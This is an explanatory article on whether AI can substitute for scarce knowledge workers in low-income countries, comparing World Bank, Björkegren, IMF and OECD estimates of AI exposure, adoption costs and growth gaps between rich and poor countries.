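# Whether advanced AI lets low-income countries leapfrog knowledge work or leaves them behind

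## Scarce knowledge workers and the idea of leapfrogging

Knowledge work, such as that of managers, technicians, doctors, engineers and teachers, relies mainly on trained judgement or the handling of information. It employs a large share of workers in rich countries but only a small share in poor ones, and the usual remedy, more schooling, takes decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do some of this work. Economists disagree about whether poor countries could use it in place of an educated workforce they never had, or whether it would mostly enrich the countries that already have one.

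Low-income countries are the poorest of the World Bank's income groups. In mid-2026 the group had 25 members, including Burundi and Mozambique. "Developing countries" is a broader term that covers all low- and middle-income countries, from Burundi to Brazil. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) puts their population at 6.8 billion. India, Kenya and the Philippines are middle-income countries, so evidence about them is often weak evidence about low-income countries such as Burundi.

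### How small the knowledge workforce is

In his early 2026 essay *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, Columbia University economist Daniel Björkegren writes that low- and middle-income countries employ fewer than 10% of their workers in skilled knowledge work, compared with 41% in high-income countries.

That figure covers countries as different as Burundi and Brazil. The United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO) separates the income groups in its *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025), and its numbers are somewhat less stark. Managers, professionals and technicians held 44.3% of jobs in high-income countries in 2023. Subtracting the ILO's other occupations from the total leaves about 15.8% in upper-middle-income countries and 13.5% in lower-middle-income ones. Björkegren's 10% therefore looks low for middle-income countries, perhaps because it uses a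 narrower definition. The share in high-income countries is still about three times as large, and the gap with lower-middle-income countries has widened. The same subtraction gives 14.8% for lower-middle-income countries in 2013, so their share fell over the decade while the high-income share rose by about five points.

For the poorest countries, though, 10% may be too high. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares employment in 141 countries. Even under its broad definition, which includes clerks, office and knowledge work makes up only 5% of employment in Mozambique, against 14% in India and 61% in the United States. Burundi has the lowest share of the 141 countries, 3.1%. Nearly three quarters of Mozambique's workers farm. Across low-income countries, 65.5% of workers were in farming or in elementary jobs such as cleaning and portering in 2023, according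 to the ILO. Most of the remaining third or so are more likely to be shopkeepers, tailors or drivers than engineers.

Comparing countries by job title also understates the gap. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*, used skills surveys from 46 countries to compare the tasks done by people in the same occupation. Workers in developing countries did substantially fewer non-routine analytical tasks, which require judgement and follow no fixed procedure. For example, of two people recorded as accountants, one may interpret a company's books while the other mostly copies figures into them.

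The shortage is easiest to see in public services. Kenya has two doctors for every 10,000 people, compared with 37 in the United States. The World Bank also points to tax offices that lack the staff to assess what people owe, and to farming households that no trained agronomist reaches.

### Why there are so few

Schooling accounts for much of the shortage of knowledge workers. Mexico Business News' *Degrees Do Not Guarantee Jobs in Low-Income Countries* (2025) cites ILO figures for people aged 25 to 54. In 2023, 46% of them had a university or college degree in high-income countries, but only 7% did in low-income ones. The shares for lower- and upper-middle-income countries were 16% and 21%. Training a physician takes almost a decade, and the World Bank estimates that a country that decides today to expand its professional workforce will wait a generation for the full result.

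Some of the people poor countries train then leave, because educated workers can often earn more abroad. Others stay but serve customers in rich countries, working in call centres or in firms that handle foreign companies' paperwork. Economists call this work service exports. It brings in good wages but doesn't help the local clinic or tax office.

Low-income countries also have a shortage of employers for graduates. According to the studies that Björkegren cites, the pay advantage of a college education is only slightly higher in poor countries than in rich ones. If graduates were scarce only because universities produce too few of them, one would expect firms to bid up their pay and make that advantage far higher. A degree also does not reliably lead to a better job in the poorer income groups. A country of small farms and one-person shops has few jobs for financial analysts. Björkegren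 suggests that even millions of data scientists working to help smallholders would probably bring modest returns, because other things hold farming back.

AI that does a graduate's work makes up for missing graduates, but it does not by itself create the firms that would have hired them.

### What a country might skip

Leapfrogging means reaching a newer technology, or a newer kind of economy, without building the older one first. People use the word for jumps that have little in common.

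The familiar jump is over a piece of infrastructure, as when much of Africa took up mobile phones without ever having had many landlines.

Many governments would like to make a more ambitious leap by skipping manufacturing. Economies have traditionally moved from farming to manufacturing and then to services, as Björkegren explains in *AI and the Next Development Leap* (2026), an interview recorded by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* describes a plan in which people work remotely for companies in the developed world, earn two to four times what manufacturing pays, and move their country straight from agriculture to knowledge work. This plan needs more educated people than manufacturing does.

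Unlike earlier technologies, AI might let countries skip the trained human workforce itself. A phone can carry a doctor's advice to a village, but there has to be a doctor. Computers took over routine mental work and robots routine manual work, but both left judgement to people because nobody could write down the rules an experienced nurse or agronomist uses to decide. AI models learn patterns from examples, so they do not need written rules. A model can offer a probable diagnosis from a farmer's description and a blurry photograph of a leaf. In the interview with OpenAI, Björkegren raises the possibility that countries which never had enough human scientists could develop along a different path with help from AI, though he says it is not clear what that path would look like.

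Four terms from economics recur in arguments about this jump, and a washing machine illustrates all of them.

- A **substitute** is an input that replaces another and so lowers demand for it. A household that buys a washing machine stops paying someone to wash clothes by hand.
- A **complement** is an input that makes another more valuable. Running water makes the machine worth having.
- **Exposure** is the share of a job's or a country's work that current AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it so. In the same sense, laundry is exposed to washing machines even in a house that has none.
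- A **binding constraint** is the shortage that limits an outcome most, so that relieving any other changes little. In a village without electricity, halving the price of washing machines produces no more clean clothes.

Readers misunderstand the term "exposure" most often. Murugan and colleagues warn that their national exposure scores are not forecasts of adoption, wages or job losses. Gmyrek and colleagues find that about 15% of jobs are exposed in low-income countries and 32% in high-income ones. The lower figure could mean that low-income countries are safer from disruption or that they have little to gain.

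Whether AI replaces anyone depends on who was doing the work before. The World Bank compares two cases from around 2023. In Kenya, researchers gave maize farmers a WhatsApp chatbot that answered questions about planting, pests and soil. Government advisers had previously answered such questions, but only on occasional visits, so the chatbot usually wasn't replacing anyone. In India, the same technology began looking up accounts and answering standard complaints at an outsourcing firm, which was work the firm paid its customer service staff to do.

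### Abundant information and abundant intelligence

Much also depends on the kind of AI. Björkegren distinguishes AI that makes information abundant from AI that makes intelligence abundant, and argues that many developing countries are preparing for the first while rich countries prepare for the second.

Language models from around 2024 were mainly good at retrieving existing knowledge, which is valuable where few people can easily use the web. Teachers in Sierra Leone, where affordable internet access is limited, used a WhatsApp chatbot more than they used the web, and asked it the kinds of questions that people elsewhere type into a search engine. The World Bank uses the term "small AI" for cheap, task-specific tools that run on basic phones and weak connections, and many of them have a similar purpose. But a farmer who learns the name of a pest still has to work out whether treating it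 is worth the cost, find the money to do it, and sell the crop.

Björkegren uses "intelligence" to mean applying knowledge by planning, using tools, and finishing jobs that take many steps. The systems that do this are AI agents, which work toward a goal in a series of steps on their own, using other software or web search. By late 2026, the best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and can also handle difficult mathematics and data analysis. Their reliability still varies a good deal between kinds of tasks.

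In a country with few graduates, AI is more attractive the larger the task it can take over. An assistant that reformats a spreadsheet is useful to people who already work with spreadsheets. Autonomous AI, which completes tasks itself instead of only advising a person, could in principle act on a request such as "work out how I should market these chairs" from a carpenter who left school at twelve. Björkegren therefore thinks that full automation might help less educated workers more than a clever assistant would. However, he cautions that even automated systems will probably need oversight from entrepreneurs and scientists with deep expertise, and that perhaps only the wealthier developing countries, such as Brazil and India, have enough of them.

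His point about the smallholders depends partly on the price of analysis. Hiring a data scientist makes little sense if the advice raises a harvest's value by a few dollars, but that gain may be enough if the same analysis becomes orders of magnitude cheaper. Björkegren makes this argument for small manufacturers, who might commission designs that once required a team of industrial engineers. He also suggests that cheap intelligence could be applied to problems that were never worth a person's time. Nobody knows how many such problems there are, or how many of them analysis alone could solve.

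### Four positions

The World Bank takes the most hopeful view, that AI can supply the expertise developing countries lack and so achieve "in a decade what might otherwise take a century".

Björkegren argues that as long as AI mainly makes existing knowledge workers more productive, most of the gain will go to countries that already have them.

According to the essay in AI Frontiers, AI that can replace a remote employee undercuts service exports, which middle-income countries have used to grow and poorer countries hoped to use too.

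A fourth position is that AI will narrow the wage gap between rich and poor countries but widen the income gap, because AI rents will be concentrated in a few places. These rents are the income that owners of models, chips and data centres receive beyond the cost of providing them.

These positions are not all incompatible, since the Philippines could lose call centres in the same year that Burundi gains a decent medical adviser. Where they do conflict, they conflict over a handful of questions:

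- Does AI that works by itself make a trader with six years of schooling more productive, or does it take her customers?
- Is expertise really the binding constraint on a rural clinic or a small farm, or would medicines, roads and credit do more?
- How quickly can a poor country put in place the electricity, devices, local-language data, written records and competent management without which AI does little?
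- When earlier technologies reached poor countries, did they raise the demand for workers there or reduce it?
- If AI does raise output in a low-income country, how much of the money stays there?

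## The case that AI can supply missing expertise

The World Bank's promise in *World Development Report 2026* of doing "in a decade what might otherwise take a century" refers to medical, legal, educational and farming services, which billions of people lack. Its estimates for economic growth are much more modest. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises the growth that developing countries can sustain from 4.1% to 4.9% a year during the 2020s. Ten years of that extra growth would make their economies about 8% larger.

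Even the claim about services is conditional. At the report's launch in August, the World Bank (2026) said governments would have to act quickly to close gaps in electricity, internet access, skills and institutions.

### How AI would stretch a small profession

The argument is based on viewing an occupation as a set of tasks. Countries have usually expanded a profession by training more people to do all of its tasks. If AI does some of them, people with less training may be able to do the rest.

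AI could lower the training a job requires. For example, the World Bank suggests that a junior officer at a bank or insurer could become a branch manager sooner if AI handled the risk and compliance work. A policy analyst with AI simulation tools might similarly take over the work of a traffic planner. The Bank thinks the required expertise could also fall for workers in short supply, including pharmacists, electronics engineers and university teachers. This assumes that the remaining tasks are easier. A pharmacist whose software checks for dangerous drug combinations still has to notice when the software is wrong, and that may take the old training.

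Tasks can also move from scarce specialists to less trained staff. With AI, a junior farm adviser could identify pests and interpret soil readings, which used to require a trained agronomist. The agronomist could then advise senior officials. Health workers without specialist training could use AI to screen medical images. Nurses in poor countries already take on work that doctors do elsewhere, so the idea fits those countries' health systems well.

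Finally, AI could help existing specialists serve more people. Teachers could mark work faster, and in Bangladesh AI imaging raised the number of patients screened each day for diabetic eye disease by nearly 40%. But the size of this gain depends on how many specialists a country already has. If AI made Kenya's doctors 40% more productive, its two doctors per 10,000 people would do the work of 2.8. The United States has 37, so most of the catching up would have to come from people who are not doctors.

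The World Bank expects the gains to be especially large in poor countries. It bases this on an idea in development economics called weak links, closely related to the binding constraint, which holds that technology helps most where it supplies whatever is scarcest. In a country short of skilled workers, that would be skills. By the same reasoning, there is little reason to expect large gains where something else, such as medicines, is even scarcer.

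AI could also help people make better use of things they already own. A small shop's till may record every sale, but the records are of little use if the owner has neither the time nor the training to look for patterns in them.

A further reason for optimism is that AI could automate a smaller share of jobs in poor countries. According to the World Bank, generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in developing countries and assist people in another 16.2%, compared with 14.2% and 18.7% in high-income countries. For every job AI could automate, there are therefore about 3.6 it could assist with in developing countries and about 1.3 in high-income countries.

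The evidence for these mechanisms is still thin, and the World Bank acknowledges that its account is largely theoretical. It cites studies in which AI helped less experienced workers in customer support, professional writing and software development do more advanced work. But those workers already had knowledge jobs, which few people in low-income countries have.

### Adopt, adapt, then advance

The World Bank recommends that countries first use existing AI, then adapt it to local conditions, and only later try to build the most advanced systems. Each step needs more money, skill and infrastructure than the one before.

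A doctor can adopt an off-the-shelf chatbot tomorrow, but it may come with assumptions from the place where it was trained. In Nigeria, a medical AI trained on data from rich countries recommended too many laboratory tests. A British model for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients became much less accurate on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different. A screening tool for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the photographs that nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics didn't match that in its training images.

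Adapting is meant to fix such problems, and the World Bank expects most of the benefit for developing countries to come from it. A developer might connect a language model to a country's medical guidelines, or give a sowing app local data on soil and seasons. Developers can also start from an open model, which others are allowed to download and modify. Latam-GPT, a language model for Latin America, began as an open model from the American company Meta.

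Advancing means building frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Five American companies plan to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than the annual output of most developing countries. India's Sarvam AI has trained models from scratch, but the 25 low-income countries are far from this step. By mid-2026 only one of them, Rwanda, had published a national AI strategy. The World Bank hopes that experience with the earlier steps will eventually make the last one possible. Malaysia spent decades assembling and manufacturing computer chips before one of its companies launched the country's first locally designed seven-nanometre chip in 2025.

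In government, the World Bank recommends concentrating on predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes or scores cases, in back offices. It is warier of generative AI that deals directly with the public. Kenya's judiciary, for example, uses an algorithm to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators, which has helped reduce a backlog. According to the World Bank, most of the gains already visible in public services come from predictive algorithms. These are useful, but many of them help existing officials rather than supply expertise where there is none, such as in a village that has never had a doctor.

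### The argument for small AI

The World Bank's main answer to weak power supplies and patchy internet access is a group of cheap tools it calls "small AI". The term can refer to a small model, which may run on a phone with no connection, or to a narrow task, such as recognising one crop disease. The World Bank even includes large models in distant data centres, as long as people can reach them from a basic phone by voice call or text message.

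A model's size determines where it can run. Engineers measure size in parameters, the internal numbers that store what a model has learned. A model with up to 10 billion parameters needs roughly 2 to 20 gigabytes of memory and can work offline on a phone or laptop. A model with more than 100 billion usually has to run in a data centre, so people need a constant internet connection to use it.

Nuru, for example, diagnoses crop disease from a photograph of a leaf and works offline. Ask Viamo Anything answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, so callers don't need a smartphone or the ability to read. In Ghana, a tutor called Rori teaches mathematics by text message for about $5 a pupil.

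The case for small, specialised AI models is that most jobs in development don't need the best AI available. Sorting benefit claims, for example, takes a fraction of the computing power that a frontier model uses. A model that does one thing is also easier to test, and an organisation that runs an open model on its own machines pays no fee per use and can keep its data in the country. Small models are improving quickly. In 2022 the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters, and by 2024 a model with 3.8 billion could match it.

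Small AI handles complex or open-ended tasks worse than large models do, and it fails more often in situations unlike those in its training data. Companies may have no reason to build it, because the people it would help can't pay enough to cover the cost. The World Bank therefore wants governments to open their data, widen access to computing power, and buy tools that suit local conditions.

### Delegating the whole task

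Björkegren starts from the same shortage but reaches a more radical conclusion. Firms in rich countries are asking their existing knowledge workers to use AI in their jobs, beginning with slides and emails and moving on to harder work. He calls this grafting, and a country with few knowledge workers can do little of it.

This changes an argument familiar in rich countries, where people worried about jobs want companies to design AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. If the carpenter who wants to sell more chairs has never been able to afford a marketing specialist, AI that helps specialists write better plans does nothing for her. AI that does the specialist's whole job might find likely customers, suggest prices, write the advertisements and check which ones worked. It would assist the carpenter by automating the specialist's work, and no specialist in her town would lose a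 job.

She would still have to judge the result, and she may not know a plan is bad until she has spent money on it. Björkegren's idea also faces a theoretical challenge, because in at least one economic model autonomous AI mostly benefits the most skilled people.

Björkegren argues that AI could help with problems that were never worth a person's time. For example, if better stock planning would add $50 to a shopkeeper's yearly income, it wouldn't make sense for her to pay a consultant $500 for it, but it could make sense to pay $1 for AI. He also suggests that businesses could become less tied to particular places. Many regions have struggled to attract enough skilled people, but a firm can use AI from anywhere with a connection.

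He also thinks that poor countries may resist AI less. They have fewer professionals whose jobs it threatens, and he cites interviews by the AI company Anthropic in which people in low- and middle-income countries were less worried about losing jobs to AI and more optimistic about it. These countries also regulate professional work less. A bill in New York would restrict chatbots from giving advice normally given by licensed professionals, but a country without such a rule could let AI fill the gap. In Kenya, where 90% of people settle disputes outside the formal courts, firms and charities might offer quicker ways to do so.

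However, even a few thousand doctors might block an AI competitor as effectively as a much larger profession could, if they control who may practise medicine.

### What a country short of doctors might pay

The price of AI matters so much to this case because the shortage of experts is so large. A country of 50 million people with Kenya's ratio of two doctors per 10,000 would have 10,000 doctors. It would need about 175,000 more to match the United States, which has 37 per 10,000.

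If training a doctor costs $50,000 and a doctor earns $12,000 a year (round numbers chosen for illustration), training the missing doctors would cost $8.75 billion and employing them would cost $2.1 billion a year. Training takes almost a decade, so the first extra doctors would start work in the mid-2030s.

Now assume instead that everyone has three AI consultations a year, or 150 million altogether, and that each uses as much AI as answering 20 difficult exam questions. Roodman and Bye (2026), researchers at Epoch AI, estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that answering one such question cost about 30 cents in January 2025, using a model that scored 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. At that price, a consultation would cost $6. They also estimate that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year, which gives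 the following bills.

| Date | One consultation | 150 million consultations |
|---|---:|---:|
| January 2025 | $6.00 | $900 million |
| January 2026 | $0.46 | $69 million |
| January 2027 | $0.036 | $5.3 million |

In two years the annual bill falls from the pay of 75,000 doctors to the pay of about 440.

The 13-fold figure is an average from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which covers five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games. The price usually falls fastest when a capability is new, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. The exact rate hardly matters for an ordinary consultation, because even a fivefold annual fall would cut the bill to $36 million by January 2027, less than 2% of what the missing doctors would earn.

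Falling AI prices matter more for demanding work. Suppose a difficult case calls for $500 worth of AI, with several agents reviewing the patient's history and the medical literature and checking one another's conclusions. No poor country could offer that routinely. If prices fell 13-fold a year for two years, the same work would cost about $3. Falling prices therefore support Björkegren's argument more than the case for simple advice by text message, which is already cheap.

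The calculation leaves out most of what makes health care expensive. A science exam doesn't test whether a system can conduct a medical consultation, and the 175,000 doctors would also operate on people, deliver babies and train more doctors. Patients need tests and medicines after a diagnosis, and someone has to pay for phones, connections and adapting the system to local diseases and languages. A country could also train more nurses at lower cost instead of copying the United States.

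Human supervision alone could cost more than the AI. If nurses earning $6,000 a year spent five minutes on each consultation, the country would need about 7,000 of them, at a cost of around $42 million a year. That is roughly eight times the AI bill for January 2027, and unlike the AI bill, it wouldn't fall 13-fold the following year.

The falling price of AI may be misleading too. In a reply to Roodman and Bye, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies are running large losses, so investors may be subsidising some of the decline. Another reader argued that the cost of finished, checked work, including failed attempts and a person's approval, probably falls much more slowly than the cost of reaching a given test score. That objection seems right in medicine, where somebody should check the answer.

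### Basic phones or the frontier

The World Bank would advise a health minister to start with the phones people own and look for a model good enough for the task. Björkegren worries that such frugal strategies prepare countries for cheap information when the larger change is cheap intelligence. He wants governments, firms and charities to work with the leading AI companies so that the most capable models understand local languages and conditions.

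The World Bank and Björkegren disagree less about equipment than it first appears. The World Bank's definition of small AI includes large models that people reach by phone, so a villager could use a frontier model through a voice call and satisfy both. Björkegren accepts that the data centres can be in other countries. Both recommend using several suppliers so that no single company or government can cut a country off.

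The main disagreement is about the size of the task. Screening a cough for signs of tuberculosis is a narrow job that a small model can do on a phone. Running the carpenter's marketing for a month requires planning, using other software and detecting when something has gone wrong. These abilities usually appear first in the largest models.

The gap between the two may not last long for any particular ability. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. If that pattern continues, a poor country could wait a year and run a version of today's best AI on a single good computer. But that computer would need to be far more powerful than a basic phone, and test scores may be a poor guide to how well a model handles month-long tasks. The World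 Bank reports that the share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020, so there may be fewer to download in future.

Small AI looks like the better starting point for basic services in low-income countries, because a year's delay matters little to a rural clinic with no doctor if the tool works offline. A software exporter, however, could lose customers over the same delay if its foreign competitors have the newest models. Björkegren's strategy therefore makes more sense for middle-income countries and for the more advanced regions of poorer ones, where he also sees the best opportunities.

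### When the AI is wrong

The thin regulation that might let poor countries adopt AI faster could also leave patients unprotected. Björkegren himself asks what happens when a medical AI makes a mistake in a country with few ways of dealing with malpractice. If 1% of the 150 million consultations in the example contained a serious error, there would be 1.5 million such errors a year, and many of the people harmed might have nowhere to complain.

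Doctors make mistakes too, and many patients would otherwise have no consultation at all, so even an AI with a fairly high error rate could improve their health. But a fault in a widely used model can recur in every clinic that relies on it, whereas a doctor's bad habit mainly harms that doctor's own patients. In rich countries, lawsuits, insurers and medical boards help to expose repeated errors. Where these are weak, a fault could last much longer before anyone noticed.

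The World Bank recommends matching the model to the risk, since a tool that is good enough for everyday questions may not be good enough to screen for disease. It says governments should test each tool where people will use it and keep checking it afterwards. However, more than half of the government agencies in its survey of low- and lower-middle-income countries had no system for evaluating their AI's performance. The Bank would begin with voluntary industry standards and use existing laws where the standards fail. Björkegren sees a chance for these countries to write new rules for AI without reworking rules designed for human professionals. Writing and enforcing them would take lawyers and inspectors, who are also scarce.

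## The case that gains go to countries that already have knowledge workers

A country can fall behind without getting poorer. If AI makes a rich country 5% richer over ten years and a poor country 1% richer, the gap between them grows even though both gain. *AI won't be the next leapfrog miracle*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Under Development, predicts this kind of outcome, in which AI helps rich countries more but doesn't make poor ones poorer.

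So far, AI has raised productivity most in coding, analysis, writing and other office work. Adding it to existing jobs, which Björkegren calls grafting, therefore does little for a country with few office workers. According to Björkegren's essay, about 57% of workers in low-income countries farm and only a third work in services, compared with 3% and 74% in high-income countries.

An optimist might answer that a country without offices has no office jobs to lose. The essay accepts this but points out that the job losses and the growth come from the same process. When software lets an accounting firm do its clients' books in half the time, the hours saved are the productivity gain, and some bookkeepers may lose their jobs. A country with no accounting firms avoids those job losses but also misses the productivity gain.

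### How exposed each country is

Murugan and colleagues measured this for 141 countries. They started with an exposure score for each occupation, between 0 and 1. The scores come from researchers at the ILO, who asked 1,640 workers about 2,861 tasks, had experts review the answers, and trained a model to score the remaining tasks. A country's exposure is the average score of its workers:

national exposure = sum of (share of workers in each occupation × that occupation's score)

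Two invented countries show how this works. The numbers are round ones for illustration.

| Kind of work | Score | Share of workers, poor country | Share of workers, rich country |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Farming and manual work | 0.15 | 75% | 20% |
| Sales and personal services | 0.25 | 20% | 20% |
| Office and knowledge work | 0.45 | 5% | 60% |
| **National exposure** | | **0.185** | **0.35** |

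For the poor country, the sum is 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.185. AI is equally capable in both countries, and the rich country scores nearly twice as high only because more of its people work in offices.

Luxembourg has the highest exposure to AI, at 0.37, and Burundi the lowest, at 0.14. The United States scores 0.32, the Philippines 0.25, India 0.22, Kenya 0.20 and Mozambique 0.16. Luxembourg ranks first because its finance industry is unusually large. In Burundi, 69% of the exposure comes from subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers because they make up most of the workforce, even though AI can't do much of their work.

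The share of workers in white-collar jobs explains 91% of the variation in exposure between countries, more than average income does (77%). Each additional ten percentage points of white-collar workers goes with about 0.024 more exposure. This fits the essay's argument well, but it partly reflects how the index is built. The ILO gives office tasks the highest scores, so countries with more office workers tend to score higher. Adding the index to income and white-collar share also barely improves predictions of how much a country uses AI.

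Occupation also affects exposure to AI within countries. Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries with suitable data, mostly because more of them do clerical, professional and sales work. In India and Pakistan, where many women farm, men are more exposed.

The gap in white-collar work between the United States and India is smaller when measured by wages than by number of workers. White-collar workers' share of employment is more than four times as large in the United States as in India, but their share of all wages is less than two and a half times as large (74% against 30%). The wage share is the better guide to economic growth, because saving an hour of an engineer's time is worth more than saving an hour of a labourer's.

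Another weakness is that the index gives each occupation the same score everywhere, despite the differences in tasks described earlier.

AI could also affect some countries by reducing the money their migrants send home. In 2024, this money was equal to 48% of Tajikistan's economy. Most of it comes from Russia, where AI could do more of the work than in Tajikistan. Tajikistan's own exposure to AI is 0.22, but it rises to 0.30 when Murugan and colleagues count this income. They assume that migrants are as exposed as the average worker in the country where they live. Many migrants do building work or other manual jobs, so the higher figure may overstate Tajikistan's exposure.

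*The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the World Bank's *World Development Report* discussed earlier, estimates that AI could assist with or automate 20.7% of jobs in developing countries, compared with 32.9% in high-income ones. The smaller share leaves less scope for gains in developing countries, even though AI could assist with far more of their jobs than it could automate, which seems to favour them.

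About four fifths of that difference is in jobs AI could automate. How much developing countries miss out on therefore depends on whether people who lose those jobs in rich countries find other productive work. If they do, automation makes rich countries richer, but if they stay unemployed, those countries lose part of their advantage.

### From saved hours to national growth

Economists often use Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978, to turn exposure to AI into a growth forecast. Under the theorem, when an activity becomes cheaper, a country's productivity rises by roughly the percentage saving multiplied by the activity's share of the economy. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of the economy and software cuts its cost by a quarter, the country can produce as much as before with 0.5% fewer resources. The theorem holds for small changes in an economy whose markets work well.

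For AI, the calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the share of output that comes from tasks AI could do or speed up.
2. Multiply it by adoption, the share of those tasks for which people will really use AI by the end of the period.
3. Multiply the result by the average cost saving on a task.

This gives the gain in total factor productivity, the amount a country produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The next table shows these steps for the two invented countries, using their exposure as a rough stand-in for the share of output affected.

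| | Poor country | Rich country | Poor country with the rich country's adoption |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of output AI could affect | 18.5% | 35% | 18.5% |
| Adoption after ten years | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Cost saving on a task | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| **Productivity gain** | **0.46%** | **3.5%** | **1.85%** |

Suppose the average income is $1,000 in a poor country and $50,000 in a rich one, which is about the fiftyfold gap between low- and high-income countries reported in *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025). If incomes rise in line with productivity, the average person gains about $5 in the poor country and $1,750 in the rich one. Both countries gain on average, but the rich country's average income is now about 51.5 times the poor country's, up from 50.

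Adoption matters more than office jobs in this example. If the poor country used AI as widely as the rich one, its gain would quadruple. If it instead had the rich country's mix of jobs but kept its own low adoption, its gain would not double.

*The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), compares two forecasts of how much AI will raise productivity in rich countries over ten years. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects about 0.7%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same formula with different inputs and expect 6.8%.

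| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---:|---:|
| Work exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of it worth handing to AI | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |

None of the inputs differs by more than a factor of three, but together they produce almost the whole tenfold difference. (Both forecasts come out lower than the product of the three numbers because wages are only part of what a task costs.)

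Acemoglu's estimate now looks too low. The World Bank cites a 2026 study that found AI had already raised American labour productivity 2.2% above a January 2020 forecast. Labour productivity is a different measure from Acemoglu's, but his estimate was for a whole decade. His inputs also date from before AI agents could finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day.

Better AI doesn't by itself help poor countries catch up, however. If the cost saving in the example doubled to 50%, the poor country would gain 0.9% and the rich one 7%, so the gap between their gains would double too. To narrow it, exposure, adoption or cost savings would have to rise faster in the poor country.

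AI could save more on each task in countries with many inexperienced workers, because it often helps beginners most. In software development, it raised the productivity of junior developers by 21–67% and of senior ones by 7–26%, according to *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements. But Chaar and colleagues found no clear evidence that savings on a task differ between rich and poor countries.

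### What the forecasts assume

The IMF study covers the world in the most detail. Cerutti and colleagues adjust each region's productivity gain for its exposure to AI and its "preparedness", a score between 0 and 1 for digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The United States scores 0.77 for preparedness and Nigeria 0.34. The two factors multiply, so a region half as exposed and half as prepared as the United States gets a quarter of the American productivity gain. Cerutti and colleagues then put these gains into a model of the world economy, in which higher productivity also leads firms to invest more. The table gives the increase in GDP after ten years.

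| Region | High-productivity scenario | Low-productivity scenario |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Other emerging economies, including India and the Philippines | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Eight poorer economies, including Bangladesh and Nigeria | 2.7% | 0.9% |
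| Rest of the world, including most low-income countries | 2.2% | 0.7% |

Even the poorest regions gain, but the United States gains about two and a half times as much. If export controls or other barriers halved the benefit that poorer countries other than China get from AI, the American gain would be more than three times that of the eight poorer economies.

The last row is the relevant one for countries like Burundi, but it has the weakest evidence. Cerutti and colleagues had no separate exposure and preparedness figures for this group, so they used those of the eight economies above it. In effect, they assumed that Burundi is as ready for AI as Nigeria or Bangladesh. The group's lower result must come from other differences, such as its smaller finance, telecommunications and computing industries.

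Chaar and colleagues, writing for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), doubt that preparedness scores work for the poorest countries. Poor infrastructure lowers a country's score and therefore its estimated gain, but people who have no electricity or can't read may gain nothing. If they are right, 2.2% is probably too high for many low-income countries.

The bulletin by Gambacorta and colleagues suggests that preparedness matters more than the mix of industries. If AI raised American productivity by 0.5% a year for a decade, they estimate, GDP in advanced economies would rise by over two percentage points more than in emerging ones. If every country closed half of its preparedness gap with the United States, the difference would fall to less than one point.

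The IMF study's results on preparedness are less encouraging, but it also tests a smaller improvement, raising the poorest group's score to only 0.48. Closing half the gap within ten years would be a remarkable achievement, since it would take Nigeria from 0.34 to about 0.56, roughly where Russia and Kazakhstan are now.

The OECD's forecasts depend heavily on which older technology AI resembles. For the G7 group of rich economies, Filippucci and colleagues assume that AI adoption in the United States will rise over ten years by 23% if it spreads like electricity, 40% if like computers, and 60% if like mobile phones. Chaar and colleagues report that the same team also made estimates for the G20, a wider group of large economies, in which AI would add only 0.05 to 0.3 percentage points to annual growth in countries short of skills, infrastructure and other complements.

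These gains are small because firms have to reorganise their work to build AI into their operations, and the OECD economists expect few firms outside the leading economies to do so within a decade. They think AI could matter much more for growth in these countries later. Even the lowest estimate isn't for a low-income country, because the G20's poorer members are middle-income countries such as India and Indonesia.

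In the World Bank's scenarios, AI could raise annual growth in advanced economies during the 2020s from 1.2% to between 1.3% and 3.6%. The best case for developing countries is a rise from 4.1% to 4.9%, a third of the largest gain for advanced economies. If both best cases came true, developing countries as a group would keep catching up, but more slowly, because their lead in annual growth would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3.

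That average includes China and India. A low-income country that was growing slowly before AI could fall further behind even while developing countries as a group caught up. Part of the growth also comes from rising populations, so incomes per person grow more slowly than the totals.

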